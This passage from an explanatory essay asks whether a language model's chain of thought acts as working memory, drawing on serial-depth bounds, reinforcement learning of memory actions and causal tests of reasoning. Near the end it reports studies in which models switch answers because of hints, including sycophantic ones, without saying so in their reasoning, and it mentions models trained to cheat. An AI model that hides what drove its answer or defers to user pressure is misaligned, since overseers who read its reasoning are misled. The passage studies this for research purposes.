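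Written steps also give a network more to learn from, which alone could explain the improvement. To check, the researchers trained other networks to predict the partial results at the input positions, without writing them and reading them back. On the serial tasks, these networks always did worse than those that wrote out the steps. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do largely in parallel, they did well at moderate lengths even with few layers.

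This distinction weakens one of Zhu and colleagues' conclusions. Multiplication is not inherently serial, although they treat it that way. Shallow circuits can multiply if their gates can take a majority vote, and Li and colleagues prove that transformers of fixed depth can compute whatever such circuits can, given enough width and precision. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyses a model that learned the long-range dependencies of multi-digit multiplication through implicit chain of thought, a kind of training that gradually shortens the written steps. It attributes the failure of ordinary training to the training method. The failure of Zhu and colleagues' small model to multiply without writing is therefore weak evidence about serial depth.

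### How much fits into one pass

One step per layer is a convenient simplification. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer with $H$ heads, vectors of length $d$ and $p$ bits of precision cannot look up one function's result in another function when

$$H(d+1)\,p < n \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of possible inputs. For 32 heads, vectors of length 4,096 and 16 bits, the left side is about 2.1 million. The theorem then says nothing about tables with fewer than roughly 120,000 entries. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the question to $L$ lookups in a row, and by Zhu and colleagues' account finds the problem exponentially harder once the steps outnumber the layers.

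Another approach is to count operations. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest sequence of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can run between two points people can read, such as written tokens. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of about $\log_2 n$, since a network can add pairs at the same time. Their upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

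A refined version in Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

Here $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. For a model with 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the text adds 80, while doubling the layers doubles the total. By contrast, a thousand tokens of reasoning would allow up to about a thousand times as many operations in sequence, if the results needed later go through the written tokens.

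No open reasoning model exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have increased serial computation mostly by letting models write more.

These figures are upper limits, and a trained model may fall far short of them. Zhu and colleagues made their model skip some of the sums in a five-by-five grid, so that it had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding between written values instead of one. They trained probes to read the next value from each layer. Skipping sums made little difference to the probes' accuracy for values of one or two digits, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger ones. In both set-ups, the next value became readable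 only from around layer 20. Three rounds are far below a limit of thousands of operations, so the failure probably reflects what this small model had learned as much as its depth.

### Rebuilding the activations from the text

The software can always rebuild the cache from the text, and a short derivation shows why. Write $w_1, \dots, w_t$ for the tokens so far and $\theta$ for the model's weights. At the bottom of the network, the vector at each position depends only on its token and position. Each layer computes the vector at position $t$ from the vectors one layer below at positions 1 to $t$. Going up layer by layer, every vector is therefore a fixed function of the tokens up to its own position:

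$$x_t^{\ell} = G^{\ell}_{\theta}(w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Keys and values are in turn fixed functions of these vectors, so the same holds for the whole cache.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the tokens are the only thing that persists from one pass to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who solves a problem on a whiteboard by adding a single word each time. The analogy is right about what information carries over, but it is misleading about computation, because the person would have to repeat all their earlier thinking within ten seconds. A transformer's cache keeps what earlier positions computed, and without a cache the network would recompute it at all those positions in parallel.

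Suppose a model computes 102 at the position just after "17 times 6" but doesn't write it. The cache adds no information beyond the written text, but it holds the 102 in a form that higher layers can use immediately. Internal activations and the written chain of thought, the two candidates for working memory, therefore differ in which results are ready for use and at which layers.

The text can also be recovered from a model's internal activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformers with smooth activation functions, two different texts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. They found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm recovers the text from one layer's vectors by trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the vector at the first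 position, fixing that token, and moving to the next position. Two texts can produce the same vector if someone rounds the network's numbers coarsely or deliberately gives two tokens the same input vector.

In principle, then, the text determines the activations and can be identified from them. But this holds for exact activation values, and two vectors can differ by amounts that later layers never use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also points out that the matching text may be hard to compute even when it is unique.

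Activation patching breaks this dependence, because after a patch the cache no longer matches the text. A memory that stores activation vectors from earlier conversations would also break it, because the current text would no longer determine those vectors.

### What one token can add

Since the cache follows from the text, the only new information in each pass comes from the choice of the next token. For a vocabulary of 100,000, that choice carries at most

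$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

The amount is usually lower, because some tokens are much more likely than others. If the software always picks the most probable token, the choice adds no information, since the earlier text already determines it. The model can still benefit from writing the token, because this returns a result to the bottom layer, where the next pass can build on it.

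An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a single token. The final state of a pass is reduced to one token before anything reaches the bottom layer again, so the model has to leave much out when it writes. Wang and colleagues argue that to pass on more, it has to write more tokens or recompute the rest. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) adds that the final state also reflects how probable the other tokens were, which the chosen token doesn't record.

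The comparison doesn't show that a vector holds 65,536 bits of useful content. There are at most $100{,}000^{10}$ texts of ten tokens, so the vector at the tenth position can carry no more than 166 bits about the text. A text would need nearly 4,000 tokens to supply 65,536 bits, and no one knows how much of the vector's capacity a network uses.

Still, a vector can carry far more than 17 bits. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a long text from it. A text of 1,568 tokens holds at most about 26,000 bits, and the vector needed to carry fewer because the model could have guessed some of the text without it. But the researchers found this vector by optimisation, and the vectors a model produces while reasoning may carry much less.

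The limited information each token can hold is hardly a problem for arithmetic. A carry needs about 3.3 bits. The answer 25,735,633 needs about 25 bits, which would fit in two tokens, although a model that writes one digit per token needs eight. The five-digit sums in Zhu and colleagues' grid vectors need 16.6 bits, the most that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could hold. The limit should matter more for content that is hard to state briefly, such as slightly different degrees of confidence in many options.

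### Written results and the six tests

Written results pass the test of holding information over a delay, but the test is easy because the text stays in view. The partial product 3773 had to remain available while the model computed three others, and only six of the 9,999 edited runs failed because a partial product did not reappear correctly in the sum.

The researchers, not the model, selected what to store in the text, both in the full version and in the one without words, and the model learned to follow their pattern. The text also has the same weakness as the cache, because the model can write a corrected value later but can't erase the old one, which stays in view.

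The evidence that the model uses stored values selectively is better. A carry should affect the rest of its own partial product and the final sum, but not the other partial products. When an edit succeeded, the output matched a calculation in which the new value affected only the steps that depended on it. In the 1,291 shortcuts, the model made the opposite error: it left out a value that the procedure required, rather than using one where it didn't belong.

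No experiment here varied how many written values the model needed at the same time, so limited capacity remains untested. The 16.6 bits are a limit on how fast a model can write, not on how much it can keep. The skipped sums in the grids show a limit on how much work the model can do between tokens without writing it down.

The clearest result is causal control of the model's answer, which followed from the edited value in nearly three quarters of the edited multiplications. As with any edit to the text, though, changing the written value also changes the activations computed from it, so this result can't separate their effects.

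Zhu and colleagues' study provides no evidence that models learn from reward to store intermediate results in the chain of thought, because they trained their model on worked examples of a fixed procedure, which showed it exactly what to write at every step.

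## Writing to memory as an action learned from reward

Training from reward, unlike training on worked examples, lets a model choose what it writes down. The model learns from which choices earn reward, much as PBWM learns when to open a gate. This is the main reason to treat the written token as a better counterpart of an item in prefrontal working memory than the activation. The idea that an agent can learn to write to its memory as it learns any other action predates language models.

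### A memory bit outside the agent

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) studies tasks in which the agent can't tell what to do from its current view alone. In one, a cart drives from an unloading point to a loading point and back, passing three places in between, and gets a reward when it returns. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so each place on the route looks the same in both directions.

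The agent had one bit of memory and two extra actions, one to set the bit and one to clear it. It saw the bit along with its surroundings. One solution is to set the bit at the unloading point, drive right while it is set, clear it at the loading point, and drive left while it is clear. The agent had to learn both the driving and the use of the bit from the reward at the end of the trip.

The researchers compared two learning methods, SARSA and a version of VAPS, in 50 runs of 1,000 trips each. Both usually found the shortest solution, which takes nine steps, though a few runs later lost it. They then added a second loading point where picking up a load led to a punishment. VAPS still came close to the best solution every time, but SARSA did not.

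The two methods assign credit differently. SARSA blamed every action on a failed trip equally. VAPS gave each action credit or blame in proportion to

$$N_{x,u} - N_x \Pr(u \mid x)$$

where $N_x$ is how often the agent saw $x$ during the trip, $N_{x,u}$ is how often it then took action $u$, and $\Pr(u \mid x)$ is the probability with which it takes that action. An action the agent nearly always takes gets little credit or blame, so most of the punishment falls on the rare mistake. Almost the same expression appears in the training of reasoning models.

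An agent can also fail to learn to write to memory. *The act of remembering* (2020) reports that two standard methods could not consistently learn to use a single bit to record whether gravity was on or off. One difficulty is that an agent can change the bit at any time, regardless of what has happened, and so mislead itself about its situation. Written reasoning has the same weakness, since a model can write 112 when the product is 102.

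### The same method with the memory inside

Nine years later, Todd, Niv and Cohen, in *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement*, moved the memory into the agent. Their model has a few memory elements, each with its own gating actor. At every step, the actor either keeps the element's content or replaces it with the current observation. Another actor chooses the response. A critic estimates future reward, and its error trains all the actors:

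$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The states $s$ and $s'$, before and after the step, each combine the current observation with the contents of memory. Bursts and dips of dopamine would correspond to positive and negative values of $\delta$.

The model learned the 1-2-AX task perfectly with two memory elements, in simulations of 20 million steps each. It needed a fading record of its recent actions so that a reward could also reinforce a choice made several symbols earlier. Without the record, it did only slightly better than the best strategy that uses no memory. With a record that did not fade, it did even worse.

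The second task was to predict the next letter in a sequence generated by hidden rules. People who had practised such sequences for 60,000 steps became sensitive to patterns of two and three letters but not four. The model showed the same limit, and adding a third memory element didn't help. The agent can't learn how to use a stored item until it reliably stores it, but storing the item brings no reward until the agent has learned how to use it. Adding elements makes storage more likely but multiplies the number of states to learn about, so the benefit soon levels off. Todd and colleagues suggested that learning, rather than storage, may limit human working memory, an idea that Soni and Frank later tested in PBWM.

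Todd and colleagues describe their memory as Peshkin's external device reinterpreted as internal working memory. An agent can therefore learn from reward to control either an internal or an external store, provided that storing is an action with alternatives. A gating actor decides whether to keep its current input, whereas Peshkin's agent decides what to write. A language model is more like Peshkin's agent, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens instead of one bit.

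### Which tokens get the credit

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model as an agent whose actions are its choices of token. Many reasoning models learn through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes $G$ responses to the same prompt and training compares them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula. Leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update, it is

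$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{G\,T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_{i,t} \mid x,\, w_{i,<t})\right], \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

- $J$ is the quantity that training increases, here the expected relative reward, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $x$ is the prompt, $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th response in tokens, $w_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $w_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before that one.
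- $\pi_\theta(w_{i,t} \mid x, w_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gave that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more probable.
- $r_i$ is the response's reward, and the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ compares it with the rest of the group. It is positive for a response that did better than average and negative for one that did worse.
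- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled responses.

Every token in a response shares the same advantage, including those that made no difference to the answer.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 17 times 6, plus 5?" in two tokens. The first is "102" or "So", each with probability 0.5, and the second is "107" or "117". The model gives the right answer, 107, with probability 0.8 after "102" and 0.4 after "So". It writes two responses, "102 107", which earns a reward of 1, and "So 117", which earns 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the normalized advantages are +1 and −1.

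*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives how the update changes the scores that the model turns into token probabilities. Apart from scaling, the change is $\hat{A}\,(e - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the list of probabilities and $e$ is a list with 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others. For the chosen token, the change is $\hat{A}\,(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is that token's probability.

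| Token written | Probability when written | Advantage | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 107, after 102 | 0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |
| So | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 117, after So | 0.6 | −1 | −0.4 |

The formula then divides each push by 4, because there are two responses of two tokens each. The "102" gets credit even though the reward depended only on the final answer, and it gets more than the "107" because the model was less likely to write it. As in the VAPS rule, the push depends on what the agent did minus what it was expected to do.

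A single pair of responses could also credit a useless token that happened to precede a right answer. Over many responses, such accidents cancel. If $p$ is the probability of writing "102" first, the chance of a correct answer is $0.8p + 0.4(1-p)$. The slope of this with respect to the score of "102" is

$$p(1-p)(0.8 - 0.4) = 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$$

On average, reward makes the model more likely to write the 102 because writing it raises the chance of a right answer. If the model answered equally well after "So", the slope would be zero and reward would not favour either token.

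### What happens to the activations

The activations also take part in the update, but they get no advantage of their own. Let $h$ be the vector that the last layer produces at some position, and $W$ the matrix that turns it into scores. The update to $W$ is proportional to $\hat{A}\,(e - \pi)\,h^{\top}$, so $h$ determines which weights change. The same weights and text always produce the same $h$, so the group of responses never contains two versions of $h$ for the same text whose rewards could be compared. The activations for a given text change only when the weights change.

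This follows from how developers usually train reasoning models, but other methods are possible. Some models carry their reasoning forward as vectors instead of words. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these are hard to train from reward because a vector has no probability that the update could raise. The paper's method creates alternative vectors by randomly switching off parts of the network, then scores each vector by its closeness to the average of several such runs. In all 12 combinations of model and test set, this raised the chance that at least one of 8 or 16 attempts was right, by up to 12 percentage points, but accuracy on a single attempt rose much less. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) also adds noise to the vectors and samples several answers from each. In *Thinking on the Fly* (2025), the policy gradient changes the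 vectors themselves while the model works on a problem. So an activation can receive its own credit when designers have the model sample it.

### Why reward would favour a written step

Writing an intermediate result earns nothing by itself and delays the answer. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyze when an agent would nevertheless learn to do it. They separate the environment's state $s$ from a thought state $\tau$, which in a language model is the reasoning text so far. A thought action changes only $\tau$. They prove that one step of policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought action only if

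$$v_\pi(s, \tau') > v_\pi(s, \tau)$$

where $\tau'$ is the thought state after the thought action and $v_\pi$ is the reward the agent can expect if it carries on behaving as it does now. The two-token example satisfies this condition, since the model already answers better after "102". Reward doesn't have to teach the model both to write a result and to use it, because pretraining has already taught it a good deal about using what is written. This gives it a way out of the circle that trapped the model of Todd and colleagues.

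To check the condition, the researchers asked 11 language models to add five four-digit numbers, with and without the partial sums written into the prompt. Accuracy rose in every model with the partial sums, for example from 5% to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 49% in Llama-2-7B. The researchers supplied the sums and did not then train the models, so the result shows that the models could benefit from written partial sums but does not show that reward would teach them to write the sums themselves.

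They trained a small transformer on a five-by-five grid. It had first learned to go to the lower right corner after the symbol A and to the upper left after the symbol B. The new task was to visit both corners in order, and the agent could now output A or B itself, which did not affect the grid. It learned much faster than an otherwise identical agent that could not output the symbols. After training, it wrote A, went to the first corner, wrote B, and went to the second. This is the clearest case here of reward teaching an agent to write the right item at the right time.

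Their proof that the best possible policy never takes a thought action seems to count against the comparison with working memory. A perfect agent would act correctly at once, whereas in the 1-2-AX task even a perfect agent must remember the digit. Hanna and Corrado draw this distinction. Peshkin's agent writes to remember what it can no longer see, while theirs already has all the information it needs and writes to improve its next choice. But the proof assumes that the agent could follow the best policy without thinking. A network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to, and then it will always need to write down some results, such as the 102, much as a person doing mental addition has to remember the carried 1.

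### Reward also changes what the network stores

Although credit goes to tokens, reward also changes internal storage. The probability of writing 107 depends on the keys and values at earlier positions, so backpropagation adjusts the weights that produced those keys and values, including the ones computed at the prompt. If the network had already put the product into the cache at the comma after the 6, rewarding the 107 would strengthen that computation too. The gradient is also more detailed than a token's advantage, because it gives each number in the stored vector a direction in which to change.

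Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked for such changes. They used GRPO to train three small language models to play noughts and crosses and examined the activations at the end of the prompt during training. The best model's middle layers changed. At layer 12, the main axis of variation initially separated boards by whose turn it was, but after training it separated them mostly by how far the game had gone. Probes could already read both facts perfectly before training, though, and they were no better afterwards at reading strategic features such as the need to block the opponent. Reward changed how prominent some information was but added none that the probes could detect.

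When the activations at the answer position were copied from one board to another at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the patch. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Patching near the network's output could therefore change the decision, but the reorganised middle layers didn't seem to determine it. Activations were measured only at the end of the prompt, so the results don't show whether reward changed what the models stored while writing their reasoning.

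*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads became active after GRPO, though far fewer than after training on worked examples. Since attention heads retrieve stored information, this suggests that reward can change how a network does so. In the J-space experiment on models trained to cheat, reward also changed the concepts active inside them.

This objection therefore refutes the claim that reward trains only the text, but reward still trains the text and the activations differently. A model tries out tokens and keeps those that lead to reward, as PBWM does with its gates, while it adjusts its activations by following a gradient, as the small transformer did when it learned its keys and queries. The test of storage learned from reward doesn't require trial and error, so both the text and the activations could pass it. The grid agent passes it. No experiment discussed here has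 shown that reward teaches a language model to store one intermediate result rather than another in its activations.

### Tokens the model did not choose

The model does not choose what the prompt puts into its context. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) defines the state at each step as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the actions as the response tokens only, so the sum over $t$ in the policy gradient has no term for the prompt. If the question about 17 and 6 also gave the weather, the weather would go into the cache along with the numbers.

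An input gate is supposed to keep such distractors out, so the text as a whole fails this part of the selective storage test. The prompt is more like a stimulus that never disappears. In Todd and colleagues' model, the current observation is also available without gating, and storage becomes necessary only when the next observation arrives. A language model can similarly store the numbers it needs by restating them in its reasoning, and the policy gradient can reinforce this. The argument from reward therefore applies to the chain of thought but not to the rest of the context.

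Even there, the choice is narrower than a gate's, because a gate can stay closed and a language model has to write some token on every pass. The model can leave out the 102 only by writing something else.

### Text that stays

A language model can't erase its text the way Peshkin's agent can clear its memory bit. This is a weakness because Gong and others found interference between old and new items.

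Software around the model can clear its old reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested this on 260 tasks in which a model reasons, uses tools and reads the results over many steps. After each step, a second model scored how predictable each block of the reasoning was, and the software deleted the most predictable 80%. The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used about a quarter fewer input tokens. The agent therefore did not need most of its old reasoning, at least once the actions and their results were on record.

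After its reasoning was deleted, the agent had a 67.3% risk of later having to work something out again or replan if that reasoning was the only place that held a conclusion, compared with 36.2% if the conclusion also existed in a file, code or a tool's output. In a controlled test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but deleting it after the agent had written the relevant code did not. The reasoning text behaved like working memory here, because the agent needed it until its content was stored elsewhere.

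That study used a fixed deletion rule, so the model did not learn when to delete. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes systems closer to a learned gate. MEM1 condenses what matters into a short summary after each interaction and discards the rest, and Memory-R1 uses reinforcement learning to train a memory manager to decide when to delete an entry. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that leaves the store intact and controls what the model sees. It hides an outdated fact when a question concerns the present and brings it back when the question concerns the past. This is much like an output gate, but it is not learned from reward.

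Clearing is therefore possible, but only with machinery added to the language model. Deleting text also removes the keys and values computed from it, so it can erase an item more completely than the labels in the small transformer, which only hid the item.

### Inner speech and notes on paper

Writing a chain of thought resembles inner speech and making notes, though neither is the same as gating in the prefrontal cortex. Inner speech appears in Alan Baddeley's model of working memory as the phonological loop, which keeps words available by silently repeating them. Without repetition, they fade in about two seconds. As for notes, Peshkin and colleagues compare their memory bit to a grocery list, or a string tied around a finger.

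| | Prefrontal stripe | Inner speech | Notes on paper | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets in | what the gate admits | words a person repeats | what a person decides to write | every token the model writes |
| How long it lasts | while the cells keep firing | about two seconds without repetition | as long as the paper | as long as the text stays in context |
| How old items go | a new item replaces them | they fade | the person crosses them out | outside software deletes them |
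| How it is read | through the output gate | by repeating the words | by looking | by attention, from the first layer of each pass |

A chain of thought resembles inner speech in that the model produces it one word after another, with each word affecting the next, but the written words remain. The phonological loop that holds inner speech loses whatever a person stops repeating, so it can hold only a little but stays uncluttered. *The Giant Hippocampus* cites Baddeley's definition of working memory as an active system for briefly maintaining and manipulating information, rather than passive access to a larger store. By that definition, the text alone is not working memory. The text together with the network that reads and extends it fits the definition better, because the network does the manipulating.

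Notes on paper are closer to a written chain of thought in how they last. Philosophers have long disputed whether notes can be part of someone's memory, and Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that things in the environment can be. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea measurable. It counts an agent as having moved memory into its environment if the agent needs less internal capacity when a record of the past is visible. In the paper's simulations, an agent with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward when the shortest path was marked on the ground than an agent with 64 weights and no marked path. Some agents also benefited from a fading trail they left themselves, though the effect was statistically clear at only one of the sizes tested. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the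 goal, not for using the trail.

Kourken Michaelian (2012) set stricter conditions for counting an outside record as memory, including constant access to it and some process that determines which parts are relevant. Martin and colleagues use a version with three conditions. The record must help with decisions, it must be changeable, and something must select what is relevant. A chain of thought meets the first condition when it raises accuracy, as the partial sums did in all 11 models. Attention selects what is relevant, but imperfectly, since old items still interfere. The second condition is doubtful, because the model can add to its text but can't alter it. Agents in the simulations used marked paths as memory even though those paths couldn't change either, so Martin and colleagues suggest that reading may matter more than writing and that the conditions may need refining.

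## How far the written reasoning decides the final answer

When Zhu and colleagues edited long multiplications, the results mostly followed the edits, but nearly every number in those calculations had a known use. A reasoning model writes free-form text in which it restates facts, tries an approach, drops it and checks results. It is far less clear how much of that text affects the answer, and a chain of thought can serve as working memory only if it affects the answer.

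### Driving an answer and explaining it

A chain of thought can have high causal dependence and low faithfulness. Suppose a user asks which of tin, lead, zinc and aluminium melts at the lowest temperature, and adds that it's probably lead. The model writes that lead melts at 327 °C and tin at 350 °C, and answers lead. Tin actually melts at 232 °C. If a researcher corrects that number in the text and lets the model finish, it answers tin, so the answer depends on the text. But if the model gives the right melting point for tin whenever the user leaves out the remark about lead, then the remark caused the mistake. The text is unfaithful because it presents the answer as a comparison of melting points and doesn't mention the remark.

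Written reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the answer. A model asked for the capital of France might write that this is a well-known fact and then answer Paris. That sentence could correctly describe where the answer came from, even though deleting it would not change the answer.

Causal dependence matters more for the comparison with working memory, because a store can guide behaviour without describing it truthfully. Faithfulness matters to people who read the reasoning to supervise a model. Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean either property, which makes some of their disagreements look larger than they are.

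### Five tests and what can go wrong with them

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the text short | stop the reasoning partway and ask for the answer | whether the model needed the rest to reach this answer | the cut removes facts as well as reasoning |
| Inserting an error | change one step and let the model continue | whether later steps build on that one | the model may find the error and correct it |
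| Swapping the text | supply reasoning written for another question | whether the content matters, or only the length | the model may copy the other text's answer |
| Probing early | train a classifier to predict the final answer from activations | when the answer becomes readable | the model may not use what the probe reads |
| Patching | copy a vector from a reasoning position into another run | whether that vector is enough to change the answer | the vector may change something other than the stored content |

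Patching leaves the text unchanged, but a vector that works when a researcher moves it may have done nothing in its original place.

### Short chains of thought in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for most later work. They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought were short, averaging four sentences. The researchers sampled 100 for each question, cut each one after every sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full text. Write $m(f)$ for that rate when the model sees a fraction $f$ of the reasoning. Their measure is the area over the curve,

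$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \big(1 - m(f)\big)\,df,$$

averaged over chains of different lengths. It is 0 if the model would give the same answer wherever the text stopped, and it rises as the answer depends on more of the text.

Another model inserted an error by rewriting one sentence of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The rewrite changed 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

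The table orders the tasks by how well the model did without any reasoning text.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AOC, text cut short | AOC, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
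| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Causal dependence on the text falls almost steadily down this order. The text changed the answer on more than 60% of the algebra questions and on fewer than 10% of the questions in the three easiest sets. The gain in accuracy does not follow the same order. On LogiQA, the text often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

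Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks, and that models depended less on it for easier addition problems. Both findings fit the idea that a model uses the text when it can't otherwise do the task. Rewording the text made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

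### Copying the answer from the text

Later studies found that some of these edits measure copying rather than reasoning. Many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 12". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports tests in which the steps were right but this line was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line 63–100% of the time, compared with 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion) and about 1% for Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). In small models, an edit near the end of the text may therefore change the answer only because the model copies the last answer in the text, and an edit to an earlier step may leave the answer unchanged because the last line is still intact.

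Copying hasn't disappeared in larger models, though. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four Qwen3 models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions with accompanying paragraphs. For questions the models had answered correctly, the study replaced the right answer in the reasoning text with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. The models still had all the paragraphs in context when they answered.

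| Model | Questions | Answers broken by the swap | Answers that became the inserted title | Answers broken by deleting a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | HotpotQA | 51.1% | 29.6% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | HotpotQA | 39.9% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | MuSiQue | 63.5% | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | MuSiQue | 46.9% | 30.5% | 7.7% |

The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters also lost far more correct answers after the swap than after the deletion. A conclusion in the text can affect the final answer more than the evidence it came from. The 32-billion-parameter model probably copied the wrong answer more often here than its counterpart did in the other study because the steps no longer contradicted that answer. It had to go back to the paragraphs to recover the right one.

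Deleting a step did little damage, but the step may still have been useful when the model wrote it. The conclusion it led to may already have been in the text, and the paragraphs still contained the same facts.

*CRoS* (2026) gives another reason for caution, based on using these tests as training rewards. A model rewarded for changing its answer after a cut can learn to write shorter texts with less useful information, so that its answers are closer to guesses and change more easily. A model rewarded for following inserted errors learns to explore and correct itself less. If a model finds and repairs an inserted error, it gives the same answer as before, so the test counts the answer as independent of the text, although the model had to use the text to find the error. High scores on either test therefore do not always indicate good reasoning.

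### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers need to control something that influences the model's answer. They usually put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark about which option is right. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

The best-known experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the result as disclosure in well under 20% of cases, with reinforcement learning on outcomes improving faithfulness only up to an early plateau. That figure can't apply to every model, because the same experiment put DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), so it presumably describes many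 of the individual settings. Earlier in 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* had reported that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than non-reasoning models. The two results concern different comparisons, and together they indicate that reasoning models disclose more than non-reasoning models but still leave out a great deal.

*Lie to Me* repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging whether the text acknowledged the hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier figure. The study attributes the difference to hint design, model version and the criteria for counting a disclosure, so disclosure rates depend as much on the test as on the model. Some patterns within the study are more informative because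 the method stayed the same. Models disclosed hints involving social pressure, such as a user's opinion, least often, and hints involving breaking a rule most often. Model size made no clear difference. A simpler keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in the reasoning text about 87.5% of the time, but in the answer text only 28.6% of the time.

These experiments put the hint in the prompt. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes putting it in the reasoning text instead, which directly tests whether the output depends causally on that text. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B each answered 50 queries 100 times with no hint and 100 times with each of two kinds of hint. The experiment measured how often a response still contained an element that it would normally include. According to the title, the reasoning text changed the output and the models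 did not report this, as in the example of the metals.

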